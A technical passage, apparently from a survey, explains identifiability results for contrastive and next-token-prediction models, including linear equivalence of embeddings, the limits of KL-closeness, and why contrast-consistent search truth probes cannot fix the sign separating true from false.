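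To test this, Zimmermann and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each latent variable with one learned coordinate and allows for changes of order and sign. With Laplace positives in a box and the matching loss, the MCC was 98.6 percent. On the same data, it fell to about 60 percent when they removed the box constraint on the encoder and used the squared Euclidean distance of a normal distribution. But an encoder confined to a box scored 99.8 percent with the normal distribution. The shape of the space can fix the axes when the distance does not, because most rotations would move a box's corners outside the box.

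They also created 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 computer-generated images of a teapot. Ten latent variables determine the teapot's position, rotation and colour, along with the lighting and the ground. The table shows results on separate test images, in percent.

| How the positives differ from the anchors | Distribution assumed by the loss | Space of the encoder's outputs | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
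| Normal changes to the latent variables | Normal | Box | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Laplace changes to the latent variables | Normal | Box | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Normal changes to the latent variables | Normal | Unbounded | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Normal changes to the latent variables | von Mises-Fisher | Sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Random crops and colour changes | von Mises-Fisher | Sphere | 45.5 | 46.3 |

The first and third rows have nearly the same R² but very different MCCs. Both encoders recovered the latent variables up to an affine map, but only the encoder whose output was confined to a box aligned its axes with those of the latent variables.

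Results on real video partly support choosing the distribution to fit the data. Zimmermann and colleagues took outlines of pedestrians in street scenes, using frames about 0.05 seconds apart as positive pairs. Between such frames, most latent variables barely change while a few change a lot, so a Laplace distribution fits the changes better than a normal one. With unbounded outputs, the MCC was 77.1 percent for the Laplace version of the loss and 58.3 percent for the normal version.

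### Augmentations that leave latent variables fixed

The last row of the 3DIdent table is closest to common practice, and it has the lowest R². Practitioners create positives with augmentations, which are random alterations of the image, rather than by sampling from a known distribution over latent variables. Augmentations affect some latent variables much more than others. For example, a colour change alters hue but not shape, and augmentations almost never change the object's class.

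An extreme version of this model divides the latent variables into content, which is identical in both members of a pair, and style, which varies. As Rusak and colleagues explain, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that contrastive learning can then achieve "block-identifiability" of the content. *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (2026) restates the definition for graphs, requiring an invertible function between the true invariant variables and the learned ones. The representation therefore contains all the information about content, but because any invertible function is allowed, its distances, angles and individual coordinates have no fixed meaning.

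Rusak and colleagues study the cases between equal variation and complete invariance, where augmentations change some latent variables more than others. They give each variable a weight, which is higher the less augmentations change it. Their modified loss, AnInfoNCE, learns these weights along with the encoder. They prove that the remaining ambiguity is a rotation or reflection within each group of latent variables that share a weight. Unequal augmentation can therefore reduce the ambiguity if the loss accounts for it. If all the weights were different, each group would contain one variable, and only order and sign would remain undetermined. On the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that ordinary InfoNCE loses, but classifiers trained on the resulting vectors were less accurate.

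*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary InfoNCE can favour the wrong solution when some latent variables stay fixed. Its diversity condition requires that, for almost any anchor, a positive can land in every region where latent vectors occur. The von Mises-Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere, but augmentations that keep some latent variables fixed violate it.

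Suppose each latent vector has a fixed part u and a varying part v. Zaliaduonis and colleagues consider an encoder that multiplies v by a number λ slightly below 1 and rescales the whole vector to length 1. If u = 0.6, v has length 0.8, and the positive's v points 60 degrees away from the anchor's, the inner product of the two latent vectors is 0.36 + 0.64·0.5 = 0.68. With λ = 0.9 it rises to about 0.70, which lowers the part of the loss that rewards similarity between the anchor and the positive. The encoder also spreads the vectors less evenly over the sphere, which raises the other part of the loss. Near λ = 1, the decrease is roughly proportional to 1 − λ, and the increase is negligible by comparison. Some encoder of this kind therefore has a strictly lower loss than every rotation or reflection of the true latent vectors, even with unlimited data.

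The distortion was severe in their experiments, although the theorem does not specify how distorted the best encoder is. They used latent vectors on an ordinary sphere and five ways of generating observations from them. When the diversity condition held, a general-purpose network reached an R² of at least 0.99 in all five cases. When they fixed one latent coordinate within each pair, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four cases and to 0.72 in the fifth, where results varied widely between runs. In one of the four, the observations were the latent vectors themselves, so copying the input would have given a perfect score, but the trained network scored 0.06.

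They also tested a corrected loss that takes negatives only from points with the same u as the anchor. Rotations and reflections of the true latent vectors are then among the best solutions, but not the only ones. For example, if the latent vectors are points on a globe and pairs always share a latitude, an encoder can turn each circle of latitude by a different angle. This twists the globe but preserves all inner products within each circle, so the corrected loss stays the same. R² under this loss was between 0.60 and 0.65. Networks designed to invert the particular generating process scored at least 0.88 with the ordinary loss, but in real applications nobody knows the generating process well enough to build such a network.

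Tests on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. When Zaliaduonis and colleagues removed cropping from the augmentations, a convolutional network, whose structure suits images, had a larger advantage over a general-purpose one. The true latent variables of these photographs are unknown, so the researchers could only measure how well a linear classifier worked on the vectors, which does not directly test whether the networks recovered those variables.

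### Weaker assumptions and near-optimal solutions

Other recent work drops some of the assumptions. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove the original result for the sphere without assuming differentiability. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) drops the assumption of a uniform distribution and covers other self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled data but need not use negatives. It still requires a suitable model of how one latent vector predicts another. It guarantees recovery only up to an affine map, so angles are no longer invariant.

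*Beyond ICA* (2026) also drops the assumptions of injectivity and independent latent variables. Its general theory treats identifiability as symmetry breaking, in which the analyst finds the affine maps that the assumptions still permit and adds conditions until only the trivial map is left. Replacing Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences breaks these symmetries only partly, because it rules out rotations but still permits changes of order and sign.

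All these theorems describe exact optima, but training on finite data at best comes close to one. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) shows that a model can be close to optimal and still have a large error under a different objective, in which it predicts hidden parts of its input. Suppose the data are half computer code and half prose, but a model treats them as 80 percent code. If the visible part of each text always makes its type obvious, the wrong proportion hardly affects the predictions. The extra loss shrinks exponentially as the visible part grows, while the error in the proportions stays the same. Including some training examples in which almost everything is hidden makes this error raise the loss substantially again, because the model must then rely on the overall proportions.

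## Linear maps between language models trained on next-token prediction

Zimmermann and colleagues could prove that an encoder recovers latent variables because they assumed a particular process behind the data. Nobody has a comparable description of how people write. For language models, theorists often start with the weaker, purely statistical question of how much two models' internal vectors can differ if the models assign the same probability to every next token after every text. Roeder and colleagues proved that the last-layer vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map.

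### The softmax model

A language model turns a text x into a vector f(x) with M entries, the embedding. It also stores a vector g(y) of the same length for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens y′. The inner product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score. Exponentials make the scores positive, and division by their sum turns them into probabilities. This operation is known as the softmax. Almost the whole network goes into computing f, while g is usually just a table with one row per token. If a model also adds a constant to each token's score, we can append a 1 to every f(x) and store the constant as an extra entry of g(y).

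Many other models have this form. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, x is the text so far and y is the next token. In BERT, x is a text with some words hidden and y is one of the hidden words. In contrastive predictive coding on images, x and y can be two patches of a picture, and the candidates are the true patch and some distractors, so the InfoNCE loss is the negative logarithm of a softmax probability. Ordinary classifiers also have this form, with class labels in place of tokens. The proof uses only the formula, so it covers all of these models.

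### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's diversity condition requires M pairs of tokens whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The differences then span the whole representation space. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 has far more, with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. But a large vocabulary doesn't guarantee diversity. If every unembedding had the same last entry, all differences would have a zero there and could not span the space. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because training starts from random weights, which gives an exact dependence of this kind probability zero.

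Suppose two models (f, g) and (f′, g′) have the same number of dimensions M, satisfy the diversity condition and give identical probabilities for every text and token. Then, by the theorem, f′(x) = Af(x) for some invertible matrix A that is the same for every text. The proof has four steps.

Take any two tokens a and b. Since the models agree on both probabilities, they also agree on the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x). Both probabilities have the same sum in the denominator, so it cancels:

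exp(f(x)·g(a)) / exp(f(x)·g(b)) = exp(f′(x)·g′(a)) / exp(f′(x)·g′(b)).

Taking logarithms removes the exponentials and leaves

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)).

We choose M pairs of tokens with linearly independent differences. These differences form the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations then combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose. Each side is the same list of M log ratios.

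Finally, L′ is invertible because its columns are independent, so

f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix A is therefore (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. It contains only unembeddings, so it doesn't depend on the text. The two networks' embeddings are linearly related, even though each network may compute them in complicated, nonlinear ways.

A similar argument works for the unembeddings. Let y₀ be a reference token and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). Substituting f′ = Af gives f(x)·g₀(y) = Af(x)·g₀′(y) = f(x)·Aᵀg₀′(y) for every text. If the embeddings also span the space, only one vector can have these inner products with all of them, so g₀(y) = Aᵀg₀′(y), or

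g₀′(y) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g₀(y).

If the linear map A maps one model's embeddings to the other's, then its inverse transpose maps the differences between the first model's unembeddings to the corresponding differences in the second. The relation uses differences because adding the same vector to every unembedding g(y) doesn't change the model's probabilities.

Marconato and colleagues include the requirement on the embeddings in their version of the diversity condition, and they assume this condition for only one of the two models. The other model then satisfies it automatically. In the first model, we can choose M embeddings that span the space and M unembedding differences that also span it, so the M × M matrix of their inner products is invertible. The second model has the same matrix, because the entries are log ratios of probabilities, which are the same for both models. Its corresponding embeddings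 and unembedding differences must therefore each span its own space, since otherwise the matrix would not be invertible.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings and three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe". We can replace each embedding f(x) with Af(x), where A = (2 1; 0 1), and each unembedding g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y), where (Aᵀ)⁻¹ = (0.5 0; −0.5 1). The last column of the table uses A = (−1 0; 0 −1), which is its own inverse transpose, so it negates every embedding and unembedding.

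| | Original model | After the map A | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(text 1) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| f(text 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, −2) |
| g("yes") | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| g("no") | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| g("maybe") | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Scores for text 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Scores for text 2 | −1, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 0 | −1, 2, 0 |

In the second model, for example, the score of "yes" after text 1 is 5·0.5 + 1·(−0.5) = 2, as before. All three models give "yes", "no" and "maybe" the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 after text 1, and 0.042, 0.844 and 0.114 after text 2, so we could not distinguish them with any amount of text.

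Their geometry is different, though. In the original model, the two embeddings are perpendicular and both have length 2.24. After the map A is applied, their lengths are 5.10 and 2, and the angle between them is about 79 degrees.

Negating a model's representations preserves lengths and angles but reverses every direction. Two models can have identical outputs even though moving right makes "yes" more likely in one and moving left does so in the other. Anyone with a model's unembeddings can still tell which direction makes "yes" more likely in that model, because "yes" and "no" are known words. The sign ambiguity of a truth probe is different because it arises within a single fixed model.

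### What carries over to a probe

A linear probe computes θ·f(x) + b. In a second model with embeddings Af(x), a probe with weights θ′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ and the same constant b gives the same output for every text, because A and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ cancel in the dot product, as they do in the token scores. So if a probe classifies 90 percent of statements correctly in one model, every linearly equivalent model has a probe that classifies the same 90 percent correctly.

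Copying the weights without transforming them does not work. In the example, the weights θ = (1, −1) give the log odds of "yes" against "no", which are 1 for text 1 and −3 for text 2. On the negated model, the same weights give −1 and 3, which are both wrong. The transformed weights (−1, 1) give the correct values, 1 and −3.

Not every training method finds the corresponding probe in each model. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights does, because its loss depends only on the probe's outputs, and probes can produce the same outputs in both models. Mass-mean probing generally does not, because its weights are a difference of class averages, which is multiplied by A between models, while the corresponding probe's weights are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A.

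Suppose text 1 is the only true statement in the probe's training data and text 2 the only false one. The mass-mean weights are (2, 1) − (−1, 2) = (3, −1), and we put the threshold halfway between the two texts, at (0.5, 1.5). A third text with embedding (0.5, 2.5) then scores −1, so the probe classifies it as false. After the map A, the weights are (5, −1), the midpoint is (2.5, 1.5) and the third text is at (3.5, 2.5). Its score is now 4, so the probe classifies it as true. The two models make identical next-token predictions, but the same method applied to the same labelled texts produces probes that classify the third text differently.

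Variances also depend on the choice of coordinates. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, makes this point about whitening, a linear map that makes the entries of a vector uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the unembedding matrix absorbs the inverse map, whitening doesn't change the next-token probabilities. Methods that pick the direction with the largest variance, such as those based on principal components, may therefore give different results for two equivalent models.

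### Models of different sizes

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues requires the diversity condition and applies only to models with the same number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues remove both restrictions. They start from the fact that log ratios depend on f(x) only through its inner products with the differences g₀(y). A component of f(x) perpendicular to all of these differences therefore has no effect on any prediction.

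Suppose we add a third coordinate h(x) to the embeddings in the example, where h can be any function of the text, and give every unembedding a zero in that position. The probabilities stay the same, so the three-dimensional model is equivalent to the original two-dimensional one. But no linear map sends the two-dimensional embeddings to the three-dimensional ones unless h is linear in the first two coordinates.

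In general, let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Projecting G onto F gives a subspace 𝓜, which contains the part of the embeddings that affects predictions. Projecting F onto G gives a subspace 𝓝, which contains the corresponding part of the unembeddings. The two subspaces have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model. It is 2 in the example, with or without the third coordinate.

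"All or None: Identifiable Linear Properties of Next-Token Predictors in Language Modeling" proves that two models give the same next-token probabilities if and only if they are "extended-linearly" equivalent. Equivalent models have the same effective complexity. One invertible linear map relates their embeddings within the relevant subspaces, another relates their unembedding differences, and together the maps preserve the inner products between embeddings and unembedding differences. Components outside these subspaces can differ arbitrarily. Effective complexity can in principle be computed from the probabilities alone, because it is the rank of the table of log ratios log(p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)), with one row per text x, one column per token y, and a fixed reference token y₀.

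The parts of an embedding that do not affect the next token can still matter when a model uses its vectors in other ways. For example, some recent systems feed the hidden state back into the network for several steps before producing another token. Hong describes a hidden state with two parts. One part determines the next token perfectly, while the unembedding ignores the other, which takes a random step at each position. Next-token prediction is then as good as it can be, but if a linear rule repeatedly predicts the next hidden state from its own previous output, the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

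### Linear probing in all equivalent models or in none

Researchers have found many linear patterns in language models. Marconato and colleagues ask which of these patterns must appear in every model with the same next-token probabilities. To answer this, they define the patterns by what a model does when a question follows a text.

Let s be a text and q a question, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model allows relational linear probing for q if a linear probe on f(s), the embedding before the question, reproduces the probabilities of the answers that the model would give after the question. For the answers "yes" and "no" there must be weights w and a constant b such that

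w·f(s) + b = log [p("yes" | s, q) / p("no" | s, q)]

for every text s. The probe predicts the model's answer without asking the question.

A linear probe on the embedding f(s) can match the model's log odds of "yes" against "no" on a question q if, for instance, adding q changes the embedding by a fixed linear map and shift, f(s, q) = Bf(s) + c, a property called relational linearity. The log odds are the inner product of f(s, q) with g("yes") − g("no"), so the probe's weights are Bᵀ(g("yes") − g("no")), and its constant is the inner product of c with the same difference. In practice, the relation only needs to hold in the directions that distinguish the possible answers.

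If the diversity condition holds, all equivalent models of the same size share this property. To see why, let f′ = Af. Then f′(s, q) = A(Bf(s) + c) = ABA⁻¹f′(s) + Ac, which is again a linear map plus a shift, though with a different matrix. Without the diversity condition, Marconato and colleagues also require that the directions that distinguish the answers lie in 𝓝 and that the directions of f(s) that the probe uses lie in 𝓜. Under these conditions, relational linearity and the linear probing that follows from it hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them.

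The second requirement can fail in a way that matters for truth probes. If the extra coordinate h(x) in the earlier model is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, a probe that reads it will separate them perfectly. An equivalent model might have h = 0 for every text, and a probe could not use that coordinate to tell true statements from false ones. Identical next-token predictions therefore do not guarantee that a truth direction found in one model exists in the other, unless the direction lies in the part of the embedding that affects those predictions.

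A model's answer can also differ from the truth. Relational probing for the question "Is this statement true?" reproduces the probability that the model will answer "yes", so if the model repeats a common misconception, an exact relational probe will repeat it too. Unsupervised truth probes were meant to find knowledge that a model has but doesn't express in its answers, and the all-or-none theorem does not cover that case.

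In many models, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is nearly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel within 𝓝 exactly when the corresponding log ratios are proportional in every context. In that case, either every context that favours "easiest" over "easy" also favours "luckiest" over "lucky", or every such context favours "lucky" over "luckiest". Equivalent models share parallelism within 𝓝, but the differences may also have components outside 𝓝, which could stop them from being parallel in the full space.

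Yet researchers do see parallel lines when they plot the full vectors. These models may satisfy the diversity condition, so that nothing lies outside 𝓝, or the architecture or training algorithm may favour models with small components outside 𝓝. Marconato and colleagues leave the question open. This limits how much their theorem can explain, because if training tends to produce particular members of an equivalence class, patterns that the whole class does not share may still be very common.

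### Embeddings as mixtures of log-posteriors

So far the results compare one model with another, and none of them shows what an embedding contains. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, make a structural claim. They assume that hidden concepts z = (z₁, …, z_ℓ), such as tense, topic or sentiment, generate both a text and its next token, and that the text and the token are independent once the concepts are known. Each concept takes one of a finite number of values, and the concepts may depend on each other. Under further conditions, the embedding is approximately

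f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b.

The brackets contain the log probability of every value of every concept, given the text. If a text is in the past tense with probability 0.9, the two entries for tense are log 0.9 = −0.11 and log 0.1 = −2.30. Their difference, about 2.20, is the log odds, which a logistic probe for tense estimates. The formula would thus explain why linear probes so often work.

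The result rests on three conditions. The first is the diversity condition for unembeddings. The second is that the text x almost completely determines the concepts z, so that the entropy H of z given x, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is close to zero. The third is that any two tokens imply nearly the same distribution over the concepts. Liu and colleagues measure the difference between these distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, and require it to be small compared with 1/|log(1 − e^−H)|. For an entropy of 0.01, that expression is about 0.22.

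The paper's argument for the third condition is that a single token relates to only a few concepts. But the condition applies to all concepts jointly, and two unrelated words such as "goalkeeper" and "enzyme" suggest very different topics. The second condition is also doubtful for short or ambiguous texts. Since the theorem describes a limit, it doesn't give the size of the error when the conditions hold only roughly.

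Even if the formula is right, it does not determine the individual concepts, because the matrix A and the log-posteriors are both unknown and many combinations of them produce the same embeddings. Independent component analysis has the same problem before one assumes independence. There may also be more concepts than dimensions. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that only a few concept values are active in each text. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, make a similar assumption, but they push the features themselves towards zero. That would be wrong for log-posteriors, because a log-posterior of zero corresponds to a probability of one. *Concept Component Analysis* instead penalizes an approximation of their exponentials, which correspond to the probabilities.

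To test the method, the researchers trained it on 200 million tokens of text and compared its features with supervised estimates for 27 concepts, using pairs of words or phrases that differ in one concept. Across models from the Pythia, Gemma and Qwen families, the best version reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. These correlations support the formula only indirectly, because the supervised estimates are linear classifiers that the researchers justify by the same theorem. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the method often did better than sparse autoencoders, but the differences were not statistically significant.

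### When two models are only nearly equal

The linear identifiability theorems assume that two models give exactly the same probabilities, which they would if both had learned the true distribution of text. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn this distribution exactly, because a softmax gives every token a probability above zero while some continuations never occur in real text. A fixed number of dimensions also limits which distributions a model can represent. The probabilities from two trained models will therefore be close at best.

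Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them and still have embeddings that are far from any linear relation. KL divergence, the usual measure of closeness, is the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from the first model, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models give each token.

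The proof of linear identifiability uses log probability ratios between all tokens, including very unlikely ones, and these ratios determine where the embedding lies. Suppose one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.002, but the log ratio of the second token to the third is 2.2 in one model and −2.2 in the other.

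Nielsen and colleagues construct their models on the same principle. In the first model, the embeddings form clusters around the unembeddings of their most likely labels. The second model rearranges the clusters and moves each unembedding with its cluster, so every input keeps its most likely label but the clusters have different neighbours. Lengthening the unembeddings makes the top label more probable in both models, so their disagreement about the other labels matters less. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The embeddings did not change, and their average canonical correlation, which would be 1 if they were linearly related, never exceeded 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have very different embeddings.

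They also looked for this effect in real networks by training image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply similar embeddings, but weaker evidence that nearly equal distributions don't imply them either, since the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. With ten classes in two dimensions, each cluster can also have only a few neighbours, and a language model with hundreds of dimensions is less constrained. However, language models often assign non-negligible probability to only a few next tokens, and the construction relies on this.

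A stricter distance between distributions does give a guarantee. Nielsen and colleagues compare log probabilities after dividing them by the typical spread of the corresponding log ratios, and take the largest variation in the difference over labels and inputs, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. The guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the bound to apply, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not tight.

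Larger networks may be more alike than the worst case suggests. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial classification task with two-dimensional inputs. The wider networks had more similar representations and, under the stricter distance, more similar distributions. They also varied less from run to run.

### Measurements on trained networks

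Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to test how closely trained networks follow their theorem. This method looks for weighted sums of the entries in one network's representation that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the entries in the other's. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two representations exactly. Since noisy dimensions can produce high correlations by chance, they sometimes kept only the principal components of each representation, the directions in which it varies most.

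The first experiment used an artificial task that met all the assumptions, with 18 classes and a two-dimensional embedding. Two networks with different random starting weights reached almost perfect linear agreement after about 4,000 training steps. In the next experiment, pairs of networks learned to recognize the bottom patch of a CIFAR-10 image from its top patch. Linear agreement increased during training, with the amount of data, and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. One would expect these trends if more data and capacity bring each network closer to the ideal distribution.

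For language, they compared four published versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The versions' last-layer representations agreed much more closely than those from three earlier layers. The original theorem does not strictly apply here, because the versions differ in size and their next-token probabilities are not identical. The result still fits the theory, in which the last layer is special because only a linear step separates it from the token scores.

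Nelson and colleagues measured the average remaining error directly, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two points, so lower values mean closer agreement. The table adds scores for an image classifier and for masked autoencoders, which reconstruct hidden parts of an image, to the Pythia scores from the first section.

| Pair of networks | Reordering and signs | Rotation, reflection and scale | Any linear map | ICA |
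|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 classifier, two training runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The linear agreement between the GPT-class models may be weaker than "excellent", the word Nelson and colleagues use for it. The error of the Pythia pair is about three times that of the autoencoders. Allowing any linear map instead of a rotation reduced it by only 13 percent, even though the theorem for this kind of model guarantees only a linear relation. An error of 13 percent of the largest distance could also be a sizeable fraction of a typical distance if a few points lie far from the rest. The researchers computed all scores on the networks' training data, so agreement on new text may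 be lower.

The last column shows how well independent component analysis removes the linear ambiguity when applied to each network separately, with only the order and signs of the components left to match. For the Pythia models, it gave 25 percent of the improvement from the best rotation, compared with 59 and 38 percent for the two autoencoder pairs. The components it finds in a language model are therefore only partly reproducible across training runs.

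### Middle layers

Truth probes often read middle layers, but the linear identifiability theorems apply only to the final embedding. The proof doesn't extend to earlier layers because their activations pass through further nonlinear layers before they determine the token scores. If a model applies an invertible nonlinear map to its middle activations and its next layers undo that map, its outputs don't change. Equal predictions alone therefore don't guarantee that a linear probe on one model's middle layer has a linear counterpart in another model.

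Nelson and colleagues assume that the later layers are locally bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they never stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. Under this assumption, if two optimal networks have the same outputs, their middle representations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most √(2L + L²) times two constants that do not depend on the model. When L = 0, the later layers preserve distances locally and the error is zero. The bound weakens quickly as L grows, since the square root is already 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1.

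They tested the idea on small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, controlling L through the shape of the nonlinear function between layers. Pairs of autoencoders agreed more closely as L approached zero. The condition is hard to check in large models, but the researchers note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

The condition is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a truth probe, because it excludes from the theorem the cases in which a probe could find something that the model's outputs do not reveal. Suppose a middle layer represents whether a statement is true, and the later layers discard this information because the next word doesn't depend on it. Two activations that differ only in this respect then lead to the same output. The later layers have shrunk the distance between them to zero, so no finite L satisfies the condition.

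## Why contrast-consistent search cannot tell true from false

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe inside one fixed language model to give opposite labels to the two possible answers to a question. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false statement true does this just as well as a correct one.

### The procedure

Burns and colleagues turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair of texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". For a film review, the answers might be "Positive" and "Negative" instead. The researchers record the model's activations for both texts, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

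They then subtract each group's average, μ⁺ for the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ for the "No" texts, to remove the effect of the last word. The table shows the result for two-dimensional activations in which the first coordinate records the last word and the second records truth.

| | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text, centred | "No" text, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (correct answer "Yes") | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
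| Question 2 (correct answer "No") | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Without centring, a probe could use the first coordinate to give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. This probe would satisfy the training objective without revealing anything about the questions. Centring prevents this by setting the coordinate to zero.

The example works neatly because "Yes" is the correct answer to half of the questions. If "Yes" were correct for nine in ten, μ⁺ would be (5, 0.8), and the second coordinate of a centred "Yes" text would be 0.2 for a true statement and −1.8 for a false one. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in every dataset, but Canavan and colleagues point out that researchers who do not know the correct answers cannot ensure this balance.

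The probe converts a centred activation φ̃ into a probability p = σ(θ·φ̃ + b). Let p⁺ be its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its output for the "No" text. Training looks for the θ and b that minimize the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part of the loss is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is the confidence term, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. Both terms are needed because a probe with constant output can make either one zero. Always outputting 0.5 gives a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25, and always outputting 0 gives a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. The pair (0.95, 0.05) keeps both terms small, with a total loss of 0.0025.

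Burns and colleagues start with a random θ of length 1 and adjust it by gradient descent. They do this ten times from different starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. Since p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ are both estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", they average the two:

p̃ = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

They then divide the questions into two groups, according to whether p̃ is above or below 0.5.

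Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) simplify this rule in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The average p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Because the sigmoid always rises and the constant b cancels, this is equivalent to θ·(φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻) being positive. The probe's answers therefore depend only on the direction of θ, and replacing θ with −θ reverses every answer.

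In the example, the probe with θ = (0, 3) and b = 0 gives true statements a probability of 0.953 and false ones 0.047, so it classifies the answers to both questions correctly. With θ = (0, −3), the probabilities swap and both classifications are wrong. The loss is about 0.002 in both cases.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models published between 2019 and 2021. Their ten datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of texts, whether one sentence follows from another, how a story continues, questions about a passage, and common sense. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and set aside 40 percent for testing.

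For comparison, the researchers also asked each model directly and took whichever answer it gave the higher probability. Models often give one answer a higher probability whatever the question, so the researchers calibrated the results by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Calibrated answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
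|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude the sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for more than 60 percent of the 4-point gain, and CCS did worse than the calibrated answers on RoBERTa.

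*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) changed the explanation of why the method succeeds by training probes on Llama 2 7B with each term of the loss removed in turn. On statements about cities, average accuracy was 99 percent with the full loss, 98 percent with the confidence term alone and 70 percent with the consistency term alone. On film reviews, the figures were 87, 81 and 60 percent. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5, but the consistency term alone still did poorly when Schouten and Bloem ruled out that probe by other means.

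Their explanation is that the confidence term pulls θ towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Well-built contrast pairs differ mainly in truth, so truth is often one of those directions. However, activations vary exactly as much along −θ as along θ, so neither high variance nor consistency can determine the sign.

### Reversing the probe

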